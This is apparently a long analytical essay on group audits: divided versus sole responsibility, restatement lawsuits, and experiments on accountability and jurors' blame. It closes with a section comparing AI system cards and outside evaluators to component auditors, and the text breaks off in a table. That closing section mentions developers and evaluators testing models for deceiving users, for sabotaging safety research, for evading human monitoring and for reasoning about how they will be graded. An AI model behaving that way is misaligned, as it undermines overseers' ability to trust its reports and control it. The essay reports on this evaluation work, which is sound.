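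Counts of divided audits from before and after the 2024 rules may not be comparable. Under the old AS 1205, a lead auditor that relied on the report of an investee's auditor had to take responsibility for that firm's work or make reference to it, just as it would with a subsidiary's auditor. According to the SEC's notice, such cases now fall under the PCAOB's general standard on audit evidence. If the lead auditor finds the report of Company C's auditor satisfactory, C's audited accounts alone may be enough evidence. The lead auditor chooses whether to do more, such as asking about that firm's reputation and independence, visiting it or reading its working papers. It can also still divide responsibility. A fall in the number of divided audits after 2024 could therefore reflect only a change in how lead auditors handle investees.

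### Lawsuits and dismissals

Courson and her co-authors studied 6,437 restatements (corrections to accounts that companies had already published) announced between 2000 and 2018. Restatements often lead to lawsuits because investors who relied on the wrong figures when buying shares may have lost money. The researchers compared cases in which the lead auditor had divided responsibility with cases in which it had not. They also looked at whether companies kept their auditors.

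| Outcome | Responsibility divided | Responsibility not divided |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders sued the company after a restatement | 17% | 25% |
| Where there was a lawsuit, shareholders also sued the auditor | 5% | 14% |
| The client dismissed the auditor in the year after an audit | 11% | 7% |

The first two rows together imply that lead auditors that had divided responsibility were sued after about one in 120 restatements, compared with one in 29 for other lead auditors.

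These percentages may rest on very few cases. If division was as rare among the restatements as it was among audits generally, only about 94 of the 6,437 involved it. Shareholders would then have sued about 16 of those companies, compared with 23 or 24 at the other group's rate. Five percent of 16 is less than one auditor, so either division was more common among the restatements or the 5 percent is a share of all restatements, not of lawsuits. Either way, the figure probably depends on a handful of auditors, perhaps only one.

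Schmidt told Texas McCombs that dividing work seems to protect lead auditors from litigation and make them less accountable, and that the evidence therefore "suggests that the international regulators were right". The figures support the claim about litigation, since shareholders seem to sue a lead auditor less often when it has divided responsibility.

Auditors as a whole may be no less accountable, because the table counts only lawsuits against lead auditors. Divided responsibility also makes Firm ABC answerable to investors for its report on B, so some investors may have sued that firm instead of the lead auditor. Researchers would need to count lawsuits against both firms to find out whether responsibility had shrunk or only moved.

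Even if auditors as a whole faced fewer claims, their audits would not necessarily be worse. The lawsuit comparison includes only companies that had already corrected their accounts, so it cannot show how often errors get through under either arrangement. The percentages in the first two rows could be the same whether divided audits let through twice as many errors or half as many.

### Why shareholders sued fewer companies

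The 17 percent in the first row is harder to explain than the 5 percent in the second. A reference to Firm ABC gives a defence to the lead auditor but not to the company, because the company's managers are responsible for all of the accounts. Yet shareholders sued companies with divided audits about a third less often than other companies.

Perhaps lawyers turn down cases when they have little chance of collecting from a wealthy accounting firm. But if 14 percent of the lawsuits in the other group named the auditor, this can explain only part of the gap. Removing all of those lawsuits would lower that group's rate from 25 to 21.5 percent, still well above 17.

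It seems more likely that the two sets of companies, or their errors, already differed. Because the group records only its share of Company C's profit, its share price would probably fall less after an error at C than after one of the same size at Subsidiary B, and shareholders would have less to recover. If lead auditors often divide responsibility for investees like C, we would expect fewer lawsuits after restatements at companies with divided responsibility, whatever the wording of the audit report.

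Timing may also matter. After 2011, shareholders became less likely to sue auditors following severe restatements. If lead auditors divided responsibility more often in some years than in others, part of this trend would look like an effect of division unless the comparison adjusted for the year.

A more precise test would separate restatements that corrected B's accounts from those that corrected other parts of the group. A lead auditor that made reference to Firm ABC's report on B disclaimed responsibility only for B's figures, so the reference gives it no defence if the error was in the parent's own revenue. If the reference itself protects lead auditors, the difference in lawsuits against them should be concentrated in restatements of B's accounts. If the difference is just as large for other restatements, the companies probably differ in some other way.

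### Why clients dismiss the auditor

After a divided audit, clients were more likely to dismiss their auditors if the other firm had audited a consolidated subsidiary like B. Schmidt attributes this to clients wanting standard wording in their audit reports so that they don't stand out from competitors. She thinks few lead auditors divide responsibility partly because they risk losing the client.

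The same pattern could arise even if no one cared about the wording. A group whose subsidiary has a different auditor already has a possible replacement for the lead auditor, and it may want to give all the work to one firm. The parent can do that with a subsidiary it controls, but not with Company C, which chooses its own auditor. We would therefore expect more dismissals where the other firm audits a subsidiary, even if the audit report never mentioned that firm.

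If Schmidt is right, market pressure already discourages lead auditors from dividing responsibility, which the IAASB prohibits. They may then do so mainly when they have a strong reason, which would make divided audits even less like ordinary ones.

### Measuring the quality of an audit

Researchers comparing audit quality need a sign that an auditor missed something. A restatement is the most direct sign, because the company has admitted that accounts with a clean opinion were wrong. Srinivasan, Zheng and a colleague at Columbia Business School (2018) tested how well several measures of audit quality track specific failings. They collected 45 kinds of alleged audit deficiency from SEC enforcement releases and shareholder lawsuits over violations from 1978 to 2015. Restatements performed best of the measures, consistently predicting all six of the most frequently cited violations.

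That is a good reason to prefer restatements to the other measures, though the test is partly circular, because regulators and shareholders often make their allegations because a company has restated its accounts. Poor audit work on accounts that nobody ever corrected is unlikely to appear in either set of records.

Restatements can also be misleading when one arrangement involves more checking than the other. Suppose the lead auditor begins to supervise Firm ABC this year and finds that B's receivables were already overstated last year. The company restates last year's accounts, and a researcher records a failure for the group in which the lead auditor accepts responsibility, even though the 30 million overstatement would never have entered the data if nobody had checked.

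Abnormal accruals are a less direct measure. An accrual is a gap between profit and cash, such as the one created when a company books a sale before the customer pays. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be, given its size and growth, and treat the rest as abnormal. Large abnormal accruals may mean managers inflated profits and the auditor let them. B's fictitious or uncollectable receivables would raise the group's accruals, because they add to profit without bringing in cash.

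American multinationals whose audit reports refer to another auditor have had higher abnormal accruals than other companies, and some evidence suggests that they pay lower audit fees. Both findings fit the view that lead auditors do less work when they divide responsibility, and that quality suffers. But acquisitions might also explain the higher accruals. A company that has just bought a business often has unusual accruals because the purchase adds receivables and inventory unrelated to its own sales, and lead auditors may be especially likely to divide responsibility after such purchases.

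The fee evidence is also ambiguous. A lead auditor that does not supervise the audit of B should charge less because it does less work. Firm ABC may bill B separately, and the fee that the parent discloses for its own auditor may not include that amount. The lead auditor's fee can therefore be low even if the group pays for just as much audit work.

Researchers also measure how strongly share prices move when a company announces profits above or below what investors expected. A weak response suggests that investors don't trust the figures. Some studies have found a weaker response when other auditors took part in a group audit, and proponents of sole responsibility cite this as support. But the price response measures what investors believe about the audit, and they may be reacting to the presence of a second firm, whoever takes responsibility for its work.

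Using a second firm might also improve audit quality. An auditor that examines the whole group earns more from that client and may be more reluctant to upset it. Splitting the work makes each firm less dependent on the group's fees. This would favour using independent firms for some components, but a lead auditor can use them and still supervise their work.

### Second firms when the lead auditor keeps responsibility

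Most archival research on group audits concerns the more common arrangement, in which the lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit. This research can indicate whether and when involving another firm causes problems, but it cannot show on its own whether dividing responsibility would reduce them.

Before 2017, researchers could identify only a small and unusual set of these audits in the United States. An accounting firm that was not the lead auditor of any public company had to list, in its annual report to the PCAOB, the audits in which it had done a substantial part of the work. A firm that led even one public company audit did not have to provide this list. Hoang and colleagues call the evidence from these reports weak because the reports cover firms with less experience of American audits, which biases the results towards finding poor work.

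Dee, Lulseged and Zhang used these reports to identify 149 companies and found lower audit quality among them. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *The use and characteristics of component auditors*, calculate that the old disclosure rule could have missed as many as 95 percent of audits that involved another firm. If so, researchers might have wrongly put many of these audits in the comparison group of single-firm audits.

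Burke and colleagues had better data, because Form AP had since required lead auditors to disclose the other firms. Of the 3,675 American public companies they studied, 37.6 percent had a lead auditor that used at least one foreign firm. This was more likely for large companies and those with foreign operations or complex accounts. Most foreign countries don't allow American auditors to carry out audit work themselves, so a lead auditor often must bring in a local firm.

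Companies with a foreign firm on the audit paid higher fees than companies without one, but were not significantly more likely to restate their accounts. The 1,381 audits that involved foreign firms used an average of 3.7 of them, for 18.3 percent of the hours. Among these audits, those with a larger share of hours worked by foreign firms tended to have more restatements, higher fees and a longer wait for the audit report. The number of foreign firms made little difference.

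Burke and colleagues found that foreign work was associated with poor outcomes only where English proficiency was low or the time difference from the lead auditor was large. They used these two factors to measure how hard it was to work together. In those locations, the association appeared mostly among less competent firms, judged by how many certified public accountants a firm employed and whether it had experience in the client's industry.

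This is roughly what the incentive model predicts, because a lead auditor finds it harder to see another firm's effort, or to catch what it missed, from eight time zones away and in a second language. Laws in some countries add to the difficulty, often by limiting the lead auditor's review to a summary of the work and its conclusions.

However, either poor work by the foreign firm or poor review by the lead auditor could lead to the same restatement, and Hoang and colleagues point out that archival studies generally cannot tell which was the cause. Burke and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to choose the other firm carefully and to supervise it more closely in difficult locations. They do not support dividing responsibility and leaving the same firm unsupervised, because that would not shorten the distance or improve the firm's industry knowledge. Dividing responsibility would help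 only if the firm worked more carefully when it had to answer for its own report.

The researchers considered several other explanations. Managers in some countries may manipulate their accounts more, whoever audits them, but the other firm's competence still mattered within those countries. Companies with a lot of foreign work may be more complex, so the researchers controlled for complexity and compared companies with similar observable features. The results held, although controls can't account for every difference between companies.

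Research from other settings gives mixed support for supervision. Hoang and colleagues cite work by Glover and Wood suggesting that subsidiaries get better audits than companies outside a group. They take this as a sign that auditors do better work when they answer to a lead auditor, but a parent may also impose better bookkeeping on its subsidiaries. They also cite Australian evidence that, when lead auditors took sole responsibility, audits with other firms from the same network were worse than audits with outside firms. Although a shared brand and methods should make supervision easier, lead auditors may trust firms in their own network too readily, or may use outside firms for simpler work.

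### Lead auditors choose when to divide

A fairer comparison would cover only audits that involved a second firm, and compare lead auditors that accepted responsibility for that firm's work with those that did not. Mao, Ettredge and Stone (2019) pose the question this way in *Are Audit Fees and Audit Quality Affected When Lead Auditors Accept Responsibility*. This avoids mixing group audits with audits of companies that have only one auditor, but any such study still has to account for the fact that lead auditors choose which arrangement to use.

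Researchers call this the selection problem. A lead auditor might divide responsibility for B because Firm ABC is well known and the lead auditor is happy to rely on its report. Divided audits would then look good even if dividing responsibility did nothing for quality. But if the group bought B in November and B's records are in poor order, the lead auditor might divide responsibility because it doesn't want to answer for those records. In that case, divided audits would look bad even if Firm ABC did better work because its own name was on the report.

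Researchers often address this problem by matching each divided audit with an undivided one at a company of similar size, industry and foreign activity, then comparing the outcomes. Matching removes differences that appear in the public record, but not differences in what the lead auditor learned privately, such as Firm ABC's reputation among local bankers or how cooperative B's managers were. This private information is likely to be why the lead auditor chose to divide responsibility or assume it.

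Matching is also valid only if the lead auditor could have chosen either approach. In Company C's case, it could not have supervised the other auditor, so comparing C's group with one where the lead auditor had full access would make dividing responsibility look worse than it is.

American data from before the end of 2024 have another limitation, because AS 1205 still let lead auditors accept responsibility without full supervision. The undivided audits therefore include both closely supervised and lightly checked ones. If divided and undivided audits turned out equally good, it might only mean that many lead auditors who took responsibility on paper did not check much either.

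### Learning from changes in the law

Researchers can avoid part of the selection problem when lawmakers or courts change who is liable, because the companies did not choose the change. Hyun Jong Park and colleagues studied what happened when some American states rejected the audit interference rule between 2000 and 2015. Under this rule, when a client sues its auditor for negligence, the auditor can blame the client's own carelessness only if that carelessness interfered with the audit. Rejecting the rule therefore shifts legal risk from the auditor to the client.

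*Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* (Temple University, 2025) found that after states rejected the rule, clients paid higher audit fees and were less likely to restate their accounts. The researchers attribute this to clients with more at stake demanding better audits. When states adopted the rule, which increased auditors' liability, restatement rates did not change significantly. The effects were strongest among large companies and those with a high risk of litigation.

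This weakens a simple argument for sole responsibility, that an auditor with more to lose will always do a better audit. In Park's results, who hired the auditor seems to have mattered more. But the rule divides risk between a company and its auditor, not between two auditors, and a client can improve its own bookkeeping more directly than a lead auditor can improve B's work. The lack of a significant change after adoption also doesn't prove that auditors' liability has no effect, since a small effect is easy to miss.

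A country that withdrew the option to divide responsibility would be a closer test. Taiwan, for example, replaced its group-audit standard in 2012, in line with the international trend. Researchers could follow companies whose auditors had shared responsibility before such a change and compare them with companies that never had a second auditor. If the first group's accounts became more reliable relative to the second's, the new rule would be a plausible cause, provided no other reform at the time affected the two groups differently.

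The American rules of 2024 are less suited to this, because they kept the option to divide responsibility. They did stop lead auditors from assuming responsibility for other auditors' work without supervising it, so they may provide evidence on the value of supervision. The SEC's notice suggests that practice at the largest firms could change little, because some of them had already started to communicate more with other auditors and to review their work papers in areas of significant risk. The PCAOB described the likely costs and benefits mostly in words, because it had little data or research to estimate them from, and commenters offered none.

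Lead auditors divide responsibility in only about 40 audits a year, a very small sample for measuring the effect of division. Suppose 5 percent of supervised audits later led to a restatement and division doubled the rate to 10 percent. A typical year would then have four restatements among the divided audits instead of two, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Under standard statistical assumptions, researchers would need about 185 divided audits, nearly five years' worth, for an 80 percent chance of detecting even this doubling. In practice they would need longer, because many of the same companies appear every year and errors can take years to surface.

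## What experiments show about accountability and blame

When auditors miss an error in group accounts, public records rarely show whether the other auditor tested badly or the lead auditor reviewed badly. In an experiment, researchers can give all participants the same case and change only what they tell them about who must answer for the work. Such experiments can help explain how hard Firm ABC works on Subsidiary B and whom people blame if the work fails.

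### Having to justify the work

Psychologists call people accountable if they expect they may have to justify their judgements to someone else. People under process accountability must justify how they did the work, while those under outcome accountability answer only for the result.

Suppose Firm ABC writes to 20 of B's customers, hears back from 11, and concludes that the receivables are fairly stated. A reviewer holds the firm accountable for its process by asking why it chose those 20 customers and what it did about the nine who didn't reply. An investor who sues only because the 30 million came to light holds it accountable for the outcome. If B's receivables had happened to be correct, the investor would never have learned how little the firm did.

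The effect of accountability also depends on when people learn about it. People who know in advance that they will have to explain themselves (pre-decisional accountability) can gather more evidence or look for objections. Those who find out only after finishing the work (post-decisional accountability) can only defend it.

### A review in favour of sole responsibility

A member of the IAASB had asked which arrangement produces the better group audit. In 2018, 15 years later, Hoang and colleagues used these distinctions to answer a narrower version of that question: under which arrangement is the other auditor likely to audit its component more effectively? Research on group audits provided little evidence even on this, so they treated the other auditor as a subordinate who answers to a superior and drew on experiments on accountability.

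Much of their psychological evidence comes through a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock. Its explanation is that people who expect to justify a judgement don't want to look foolish, so they search for weaknesses in their reasoning before others do. In experiments, such people considered more of the relevant evidence, depended less on the order in which it arrived, and revised their first estimates more readily. On this evidence, an auditor at B who began with the managers' optimistic list of expected payments would be less likely to cling to it when customers started complaining of money trouble.

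Holding people accountable for outcomes weakened some of these benefits. They put less effort into their strategies and were less aware of how they reached their judgements.

Accountability does not give people knowledge they lack, so an auditor who misunderstands statistical sampling will not choose a better sample just because someone will review the work. Accountability can even make judgements worse when someone who seems to know the subject supplies irrelevant information, because using that information is easy to justify. A lead auditor that briefs Firm ABC on B's risks without knowing B well could cause this problem.

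Hoang and colleagues then checked whether auditors behave like the people in psychology experiments. In a survey by Gibbins and Newton, 155 partners, managers and staff at audit firms said they felt pressure to account for their work every day. Other researchers gave auditors realistic tasks, such as judging whether a client's customers would pay. Auditors who were held accountable generally did better, provided they knew enough to do the task. But when they knew what a superior or the client's managers wanted, they adjusted their evidence and conclusions to match.

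From this, Hoang and colleagues drew "a clear answer" in favour of sole responsibility. A lead auditor who takes sole responsibility tells Firm ABC in its instructions, from the beginning, that it must justify its process. They think that if responsibility is divided, Firm ABC is accountable mainly for the outcome, and mostly afterwards, to an inspector or a court.

### Whether the analogy holds

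This conclusion depends heavily on Hoang and colleagues' assumption that a lead auditor with sole responsibility gets more involved in the other firm's work. The standard setters they consulted thought the assumption was reasonable. The researchers took the details from the IAASB's December 2002 draft.

The evidence therefore supports supervision, whoever is responsible for the opinion. Under the PCAOB's old AS 1205, a lead auditor could take full responsibility for B while hardly looking at Firm ABC's work, and accountability research gives no reason to expect Firm ABC to do better work in that case. The same research would also support a rule that required the lead auditor to supervise Firm ABC and made both firms liable to investors.

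The treatment of timing is also questionable. In the experiments, people do better work because they expect to be accountable, even if nobody questions them until later. Under American rules, Firm ABC knows in advance about the plan to divide responsibility, so it can foresee that its report will become public and that PCAOB inspectors may read its working papers. Inspectors judge how a firm did its work, so the prospect of inspection is a form of process accountability. It is probably weaker than the prospect of a lead auditor's review, because that review is almost certain to happen within weeks, while an inspector may never open the file.

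Another difficulty is that a supervised firm knows what its supervisor wants, so if the lead auditor stresses the deadline and the fee in its letter, Firm ABC will look for savings. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that if the lead auditor puts too much weight on cost, the choice between the two arrangements makes no difference to audit quality.

Hoang, Luo and Salterio (2018), in *Appendix to Group audits*, describe a firm under divided responsibility as answering to readers whose preferences it does not know. By their own evidence this is an advantage, because the firm has no favoured answer to aim for, but they do not count it in favour of division. However, B's managers are much closer to the firm than those readers are, and they would rather not write off 30 million. If the lead auditor stays away, they may become the audience that matters most to Firm ABC.

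Hoang and colleagues also had to do their review quickly, to fit between two meetings of standard setters that are normally eight to ten weeks apart. They kept 58 psychology articles, 32 of which came from Lerner and Tetlock's review rather than their own database searches. They had only 24 articles about group audits or audits spread over several locations, and few of those examined how auditors behave. The psychological evidence is substantial, but applying findings about subordinates in a laboratory to independent firms in other countries relies largely on analogy.

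### Reminding the other auditor of its duty

Hoang and colleagues treat a lead auditor's detailed instructions as a benefit of sole responsibility. Zhu and Phang (2023), in *How do lead auditor instructions influence component auditors' evidence collection decisions?*, looked for a drawback. They interviewed 14 auditors in China who work on components for lead auditors elsewhere, and all 14 stressed the importance of following instructions in detail. One manager complained that American lead auditors want large samples even from a small subsidiary, so a junior can spend several afternoons pulling invoices out of paper files. Another said that managers of Chinese companies often bypass formal controls, and that finding the real risks mattered more than finding a missing signature.

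Zhu and Phang suspected that auditors who concentrate on how to complete each step overlook its purpose. They tested a remedy on 59 senior auditors in China. Each auditor played the person in charge of auditing a hardware company's Chinese subsidiary, and planned tests of its controls over sales and customers' payments, the area where errors like the one in B's receivables arise.

All 59 participants received typical instructions from a lead auditor. Zhu and Phang also gave 33 of them a short prompt asking them to name a duty they had regarding the group audit opinion and one strategy for collecting evidence that would fulfil it. Everyone then listed the evidence they would collect and the tests of controls they would perform. Two people counted the valid answers, such as matching contracts to invoices and shipping notes.

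Zhu and Phang repeated the experiment with 42 senior auditors in Australia. In a third experiment, with 94 in China, they also varied the instructions. Half the auditors had to "think specifically about each control procedure", and the other half to "think broadly about all of the control procedures collectively".

| Experiment | Evidence items, with prompt | Without | Tests of controls, with prompt | Without |
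|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, typical instructions | 5.21 | 3.23 | 3.61 | 2.38 |
| Australia, typical instructions | 4.62 | 2.33 | 2.86 | 1.52 |
| China, "think specifically" | 6.88 | 3.27 | 4.64 | 2.32 |
| China, "think broadly" | 5.58 | 5.22 | 4.00 | 3.87 |

The prompt raised the number of valid answers by between about half and double when auditors had typical or narrow instructions. It made almost no difference for auditors with broad instructions, because they already listed more. A lead auditor might get much of this benefit by explaining the purpose of the work instead of sending only a list of steps.

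The prompt reminded auditors of a duty and also asked them for a strategy for collecting evidence just before they had to list evidence, which may have given them a head start. A head start should also have helped under broad instructions, but the prompt hardly helped there, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A longer list also doesn't necessarily make a better audit. The participants planned tests but did not carry them out, so Zhu and Phang could not measure whether the prompt would help anyone find an overstatement. Zhu and Phang assumed that more valid evidence is better, which is reasonable as long as the extra items address the real risk.

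Zhu and Phang report that, if the prompt had no effect, there would be a less than 1 percent chance of seeing an increase in tests of controls as large as the one in the first experiment. Their own figures imply a chance of about 4 percent, which is still fairly low.

Their explanation of why the prompt seems to work has a more serious problem. They argue that it makes auditors worry more about regulators, and prompted auditors did rate their concern higher, at 6.62 against 4.13 on an 11-point scale. But for the link between this worry and the extra evidence, they print an estimate of 0.03 with a range of 0.07 to 0.13, which doesn't contain the estimate. The range is probably missing a minus sign. A range from minus 0.07 to 0.13 would fit the other numbers, but it includes zero, so it would not establish the link.

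### Whether sole responsibility weakens the other firm's sense of duty

Zhu and Phang suggest that other auditors feel little responsibility because they do not sign the group opinion. PwC raised a similar concern when the IAASB was revising its standard. In the first experiment, auditors who did not receive the prompt scored 4.58 out of 11 for felt responsibility, while those who did scored 8.72. The Australian scores were almost the same.

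The low scores partly reflect how Zhu and Phang measured responsibility. They averaged two ratings, one of which covered whether participants had been told during the study to think about duty. Those who had not seen that prompt could truthfully answer no, which lowered their average however conscientious they were.

The interviews gave mixed evidence. One manager said the other auditors were "jointly responsible" for the group audit. One senior feared no penalty because they believed only local auditing standards applied. Many of the others worried that an inspection could harm their careers.

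An economic experiment gives some support to the idea that taking instructions weakens a sense of duty. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, describe work by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people could delegate a decision about sharing money to someone else. Delegation led to more unfair outcomes. The explanation given was that those who delegated felt less responsible, while those who received the decision felt they were only following orders. Firm ABC might also feel it is only following orders if it receives a list of tests for B without being told their purpose.

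These experiments don't establish that the other auditor becomes careless when the lead auditor takes sole responsibility. Zhu and Phang's participants all worked under instructions from a lead auditor. No group was told that it would instead sign its own public report and that nobody would review its work. The experiments show that auditors plan more work when reminded of their duty, but not that dividing responsibility makes that duty stronger.

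If sole responsibility does weaken it, a lead auditor can easily remedy this by adding a prompt to its instructions, without changing who signs the opinion. But it should choose the prompt carefully. Zhu and Phang cite an experiment by Asare, Brenk and Majoor in which other auditors had to imagine the lead auditor's point of view. This led those outside the lead auditor's network to plan more effective tests, but those inside it to plan less effective ones.

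### How jurors assign blame

How much care each firm takes depends partly on what it expects to happen after a failure, which in the United States can include a jury trial. *Trial Preparation Factors That Auditors Should Consider in Assessing Litigation Risk* (2022) cites research showing that most audit disputes end in a settlement whose terms depend mainly on the verdict the lawyers expect. Jurors' views can therefore affect what an auditor pays even if the case never reaches a jury.

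In a doctoral thesis from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, *When assuming less responsibility backfires*, Cao (2020) tested how jurors react when a lead auditor divides responsibility. Cao varied whether the lead auditor divided or assumed responsibility, whether the failure was in its own part of the audit or the other firm's, and whether the lead partner signed the report by name.

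Dividing responsibility reduced the lead auditor's liability when the failure was in the other firm's part of the audit, as the rules are designed to do, but increased it when the failure was in the lead auditor's own part. For example, if an error in the parent company's inventory had been missed, Cao's result implies that jurors would judge the lead auditor more harshly for having referred to Firm ABC's work on B, even though the reference has nothing to do with the error. Perhaps they expect a firm that took on less of the audit to do the rest well.

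Cao's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear whether dividing responsibility helps a lead auditor overall. That also depends on where failures occur. B holds 20 percent of the group's assets, so if failures were spread in proportion to assets, four out of five would occur outside B. Dividing responsibility would then reduce the lead auditor's average liability only if it reduced liability for a failure at B by more than four times as much as it increased liability for a failure elsewhere. If B is much riskier than the rest of the group, a smaller reduction would be enough.

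The finding also adds to the lawsuit figures from Texas McCombs. If actual jurors react as Cao found, dividing responsibility should leave lead auditors worse off, not just unprotected, when the error was their own.

The lead partner's signature generally led to fewer negligence verdicts, because it made the auditor seem more credible. Putting a name in an audit report therefore does not necessarily attract blame. But the signature differs from a reference to Firm ABC, because a lead partner who signs personally is accepting responsibility, while the reference limits it.

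Jurors also care about how much control the lead auditor seemed to have. In a Washington State University dissertation, *Jurors' Liability Assignment Under Group Audit Failures*, Fu (2022) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was easier to foresee once we know it happened. People eligible for jury service read about a lawsuit over a failed group audit. Those who knew the outcome showed hindsight bias, and they showed more when the other auditor belonged to the lead auditor's network. Participants who showed more bias assigned more liability.

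In a second experiment, Fu tested a defence in which the lead auditor argued that it had limited control over the other auditor. This defence reduced both hindsight bias and liability, but only if the other auditor came from outside the network. Jurors apparently did not accept the argument if Firm ABC shared the lead auditor's brand.

This could give lead auditors a bad incentive. Closer supervision makes a 30 million error less likely to go undetected, but if one does, the supervision may make the lead auditor look more in control and therefore more to blame. A lead auditor worried about juries might prefer an outside firm, or supervise its current firm less closely. The international standard limits the second option by requiring the lead auditor to be involved.

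Other juror research suggests that relying on someone else's work can itself count against auditors when a company has many sites. In *Does Susceptibility to the Numerosity Heuristic Impact Juror Assessments of Auditors' Liability?*, jurors considered auditors more negligent if they had relied on the client's internal auditors at a company with several locations. The same reliance made no difference at a company with one location. Internal auditors are the client's employees, so jurors may be more forgiving when the lead auditor relies on an independent firm.

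*Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment of auditor legal culpability* (Brown, Majors and Peecher, 2020) cites earlier findings that jurors judge audit firms too severely when fraud emerges after a clean opinion. A lead auditor may therefore want to divide responsibility even if it would have supervised Firm ABC well, because it doesn't trust a jury to recognise good supervision after a failure.

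### Delegating a decision to avoid punishment

Bartling and Fischbacher tested more directly whether people delegate to escape blame. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a decider, a possible delegate and two recipients. The decider could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to the decider and the delegate and 1 to each recipient. In some versions, the decider could pass the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it. A recipient could then spend 1 point to take up to 7 points away from the others.

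Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated the choice and the delegate chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.31 points, while the delegate lost 3.96. When recipients could punish, 56 percent of deciders delegated, compared with 17 percent when recipients could not. Delegating also left deciders with the most points after punishment, an average of 5.93, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

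The option to delegate shifted the blame but apparently did not make unfair outcomes more common. When punishment was possible, 39 percent of groups ended with the unfair split if deciders could delegate, and 38 percent if they could not. But Bartling and Fischbacher had only 36 groups with the option and 32 without it, so they could have missed a modest difference.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments by how much each person's choice raised the chance of an unfair outcome. Across the groups that could delegate and punish, that chance was about 39 percent before anyone had chosen. Delegating raised it only to 40 percent, the share of delegates who chose the unfair split. A delegate who chose unfairly then raised it to 100 percent. Recipients punished deciders more than this calculation suggests, giving them about a quarter of the combined punishment for decider and delegate.

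By the same reasoning, people would blame a lead auditor very little for dividing responsibility with a firm that had a good record, but much more if the lead auditor knew the firm was weak. American rules come close to this by requiring the lead auditor to determine that the other firm is familiar with the relevant requirements, though that standard is easy to meet.

Shifting blame to another person worked better than shifting it to luck. In another version of the experiment, deciders could leave the choice to a computerised die, which picked the unfair split 40 percent of the time. Those who did lost 2.98 points if the result was unfair, compared with 4.64 if they chose the unfair split themselves.

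People may escape some blame even if they keep control. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which a decider could take money from an intermediary who would otherwise have had to share it with a recipient. Observers punished the decider less for this than for keeping the money directly, although the intermediary had no money left to share. People might similarly blame a lead auditor less for dictating inadequate tests to Firm ABC than for having its own staff do them, at least if they knew that a second firm was involved.

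In the game, the delegate chose the unfair split deliberately and profited from it, while an auditor who overlooks an error in B's receivables has usually made a mistake. Recipients may have been punishing greed, so an honest mistake might shift less blame, or none.

### What investors infer from the report

Jurors' reactions to a failure are a poor guide to investors' reactions, because investors see the audit report before anything has gone wrong. Standard setters had also wanted to know how readers interpret the two kinds of report. Hoang and colleagues say in the appendix to their review that they left this question out because it would have needed a different body of research and a second team.

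They did identify the main risk, which is that readers may assume one firm did the whole audit if the lead auditor takes sole responsibility and does not mention Firm ABC. That assumption could become less accurate over time because European law now makes companies change auditors periodically, which may leave a parent and its subsidiaries with different firms.

*Assume or Divide Responsibility?*, an experiment presented at an accounting conference in April 2022, tested how investors react to the lead auditor's choice, but its abstract gives no results. In *How Does Disclosure of Component Auditor Use Affect Nonprofessional Investors' Perceptions*, Hux (2021) asks how ordinary investors respond when a company discloses that other auditors took part. Lead auditors can make that disclosure on Form AP while keeping full responsibility, so the answer would not show how investors react to divided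 responsibility.

### Firms that work together every year

The lead auditor and Firm ABC may audit the same group for a decade. Bartling and Fischbacher had one set of students play ten rounds, and deciders delegated in 53 percent of cases in the first five rounds and 66 percent in the last five. Recipients did not become harsher towards them. But Bartling and Fischbacher formed new groups at random each round, so nobody could build a reputation or avoid a delegate who had behaved badly.

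A lead auditor that finds thin working papers this year can ask for more next year or press the group to replace Firm ABC. The prospect of future work may keep Firm ABC careful even if it has no liability to investors. But familiarity could have the opposite effect if a lead auditor that has found nothing wrong for five years begins to read fewer papers.

Zhu and Phang's participants were working auditors, and those in the first experiment had worked on an average of about five group audits, so they brought habits from real relationships. But they spent only 38 minutes on the case. A prompt that doubles the length of a list the first time an auditor reads it might be followed mechanically by the third year.

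Using strangers to the firms is less of a problem in studies of mock jurors, because real jurors are strangers to the firms too and hear a case only once. But real jurors also listen to opposing lawyers and expert witnesses, often for days, and have to agree on a verdict. A firm that depends on a legal distinction, such as the one between its own part of the audit and B's, could explain it at greater length at trial than in a written summary.

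A closer test of the two arrangements would give working auditors the role of Firm ABC over several simulated years. Half would know that a lead auditor would review their work and sign alone. The other half would know that nobody would review their work and that their own report would be public. Researchers could hide an error in the receivables and count how often each group found it.

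## Who should answer when one AI evaluation rests on another

When a company releases an advanced AI model, it usually publishes a safety report, often called a system card. The report describes how the company tested for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. Outside evaluators often supply part of the evidence, and AI models do much of the grading. If an evaluator or an AI grader misses something, a reader of the report is in the same position as an investor reading group accounts that include Subsidiary B.

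### Three layers of evidence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Anthropic also let outside evaluators test different versions of the model, and their findings contribute to its risk assessments and its decision to launch. It does this under a compliance framework covering California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

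OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two contributions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. SecureBio tested the Astra model, and it also wrote 322 questions on laboratory virology that OpenAI put to the model in-house. SecureBio cannot answer for how OpenAI ran that in-house test.

Both the developer and the outside evaluators used AI models to evaluate Astra. OpenAI had an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, check Astra's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, for signs that Astra was reasoning about how it would be graded. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, used other AI models to simulate the computer systems that Astra could attack.

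These layers resemble a group audit, except that a lead auditor is independent of the group, whereas a developer built the model and wants to sell it. The developer is in the position of the group's managers but writes the report an auditor would sign. Its in-house tests are therefore closer to a company's own bookkeeping than to an audit.

### What developers disclose about outside evaluators

OpenAI names five outside organisations that tested Astra, and describes the access or the limits that each had.

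| Evaluator | What it tested | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Attacks outside the assigned task, sabotage of safety research, how easily humans can monitor the model | Limited time; could not complete its multi-step monitoring tests |
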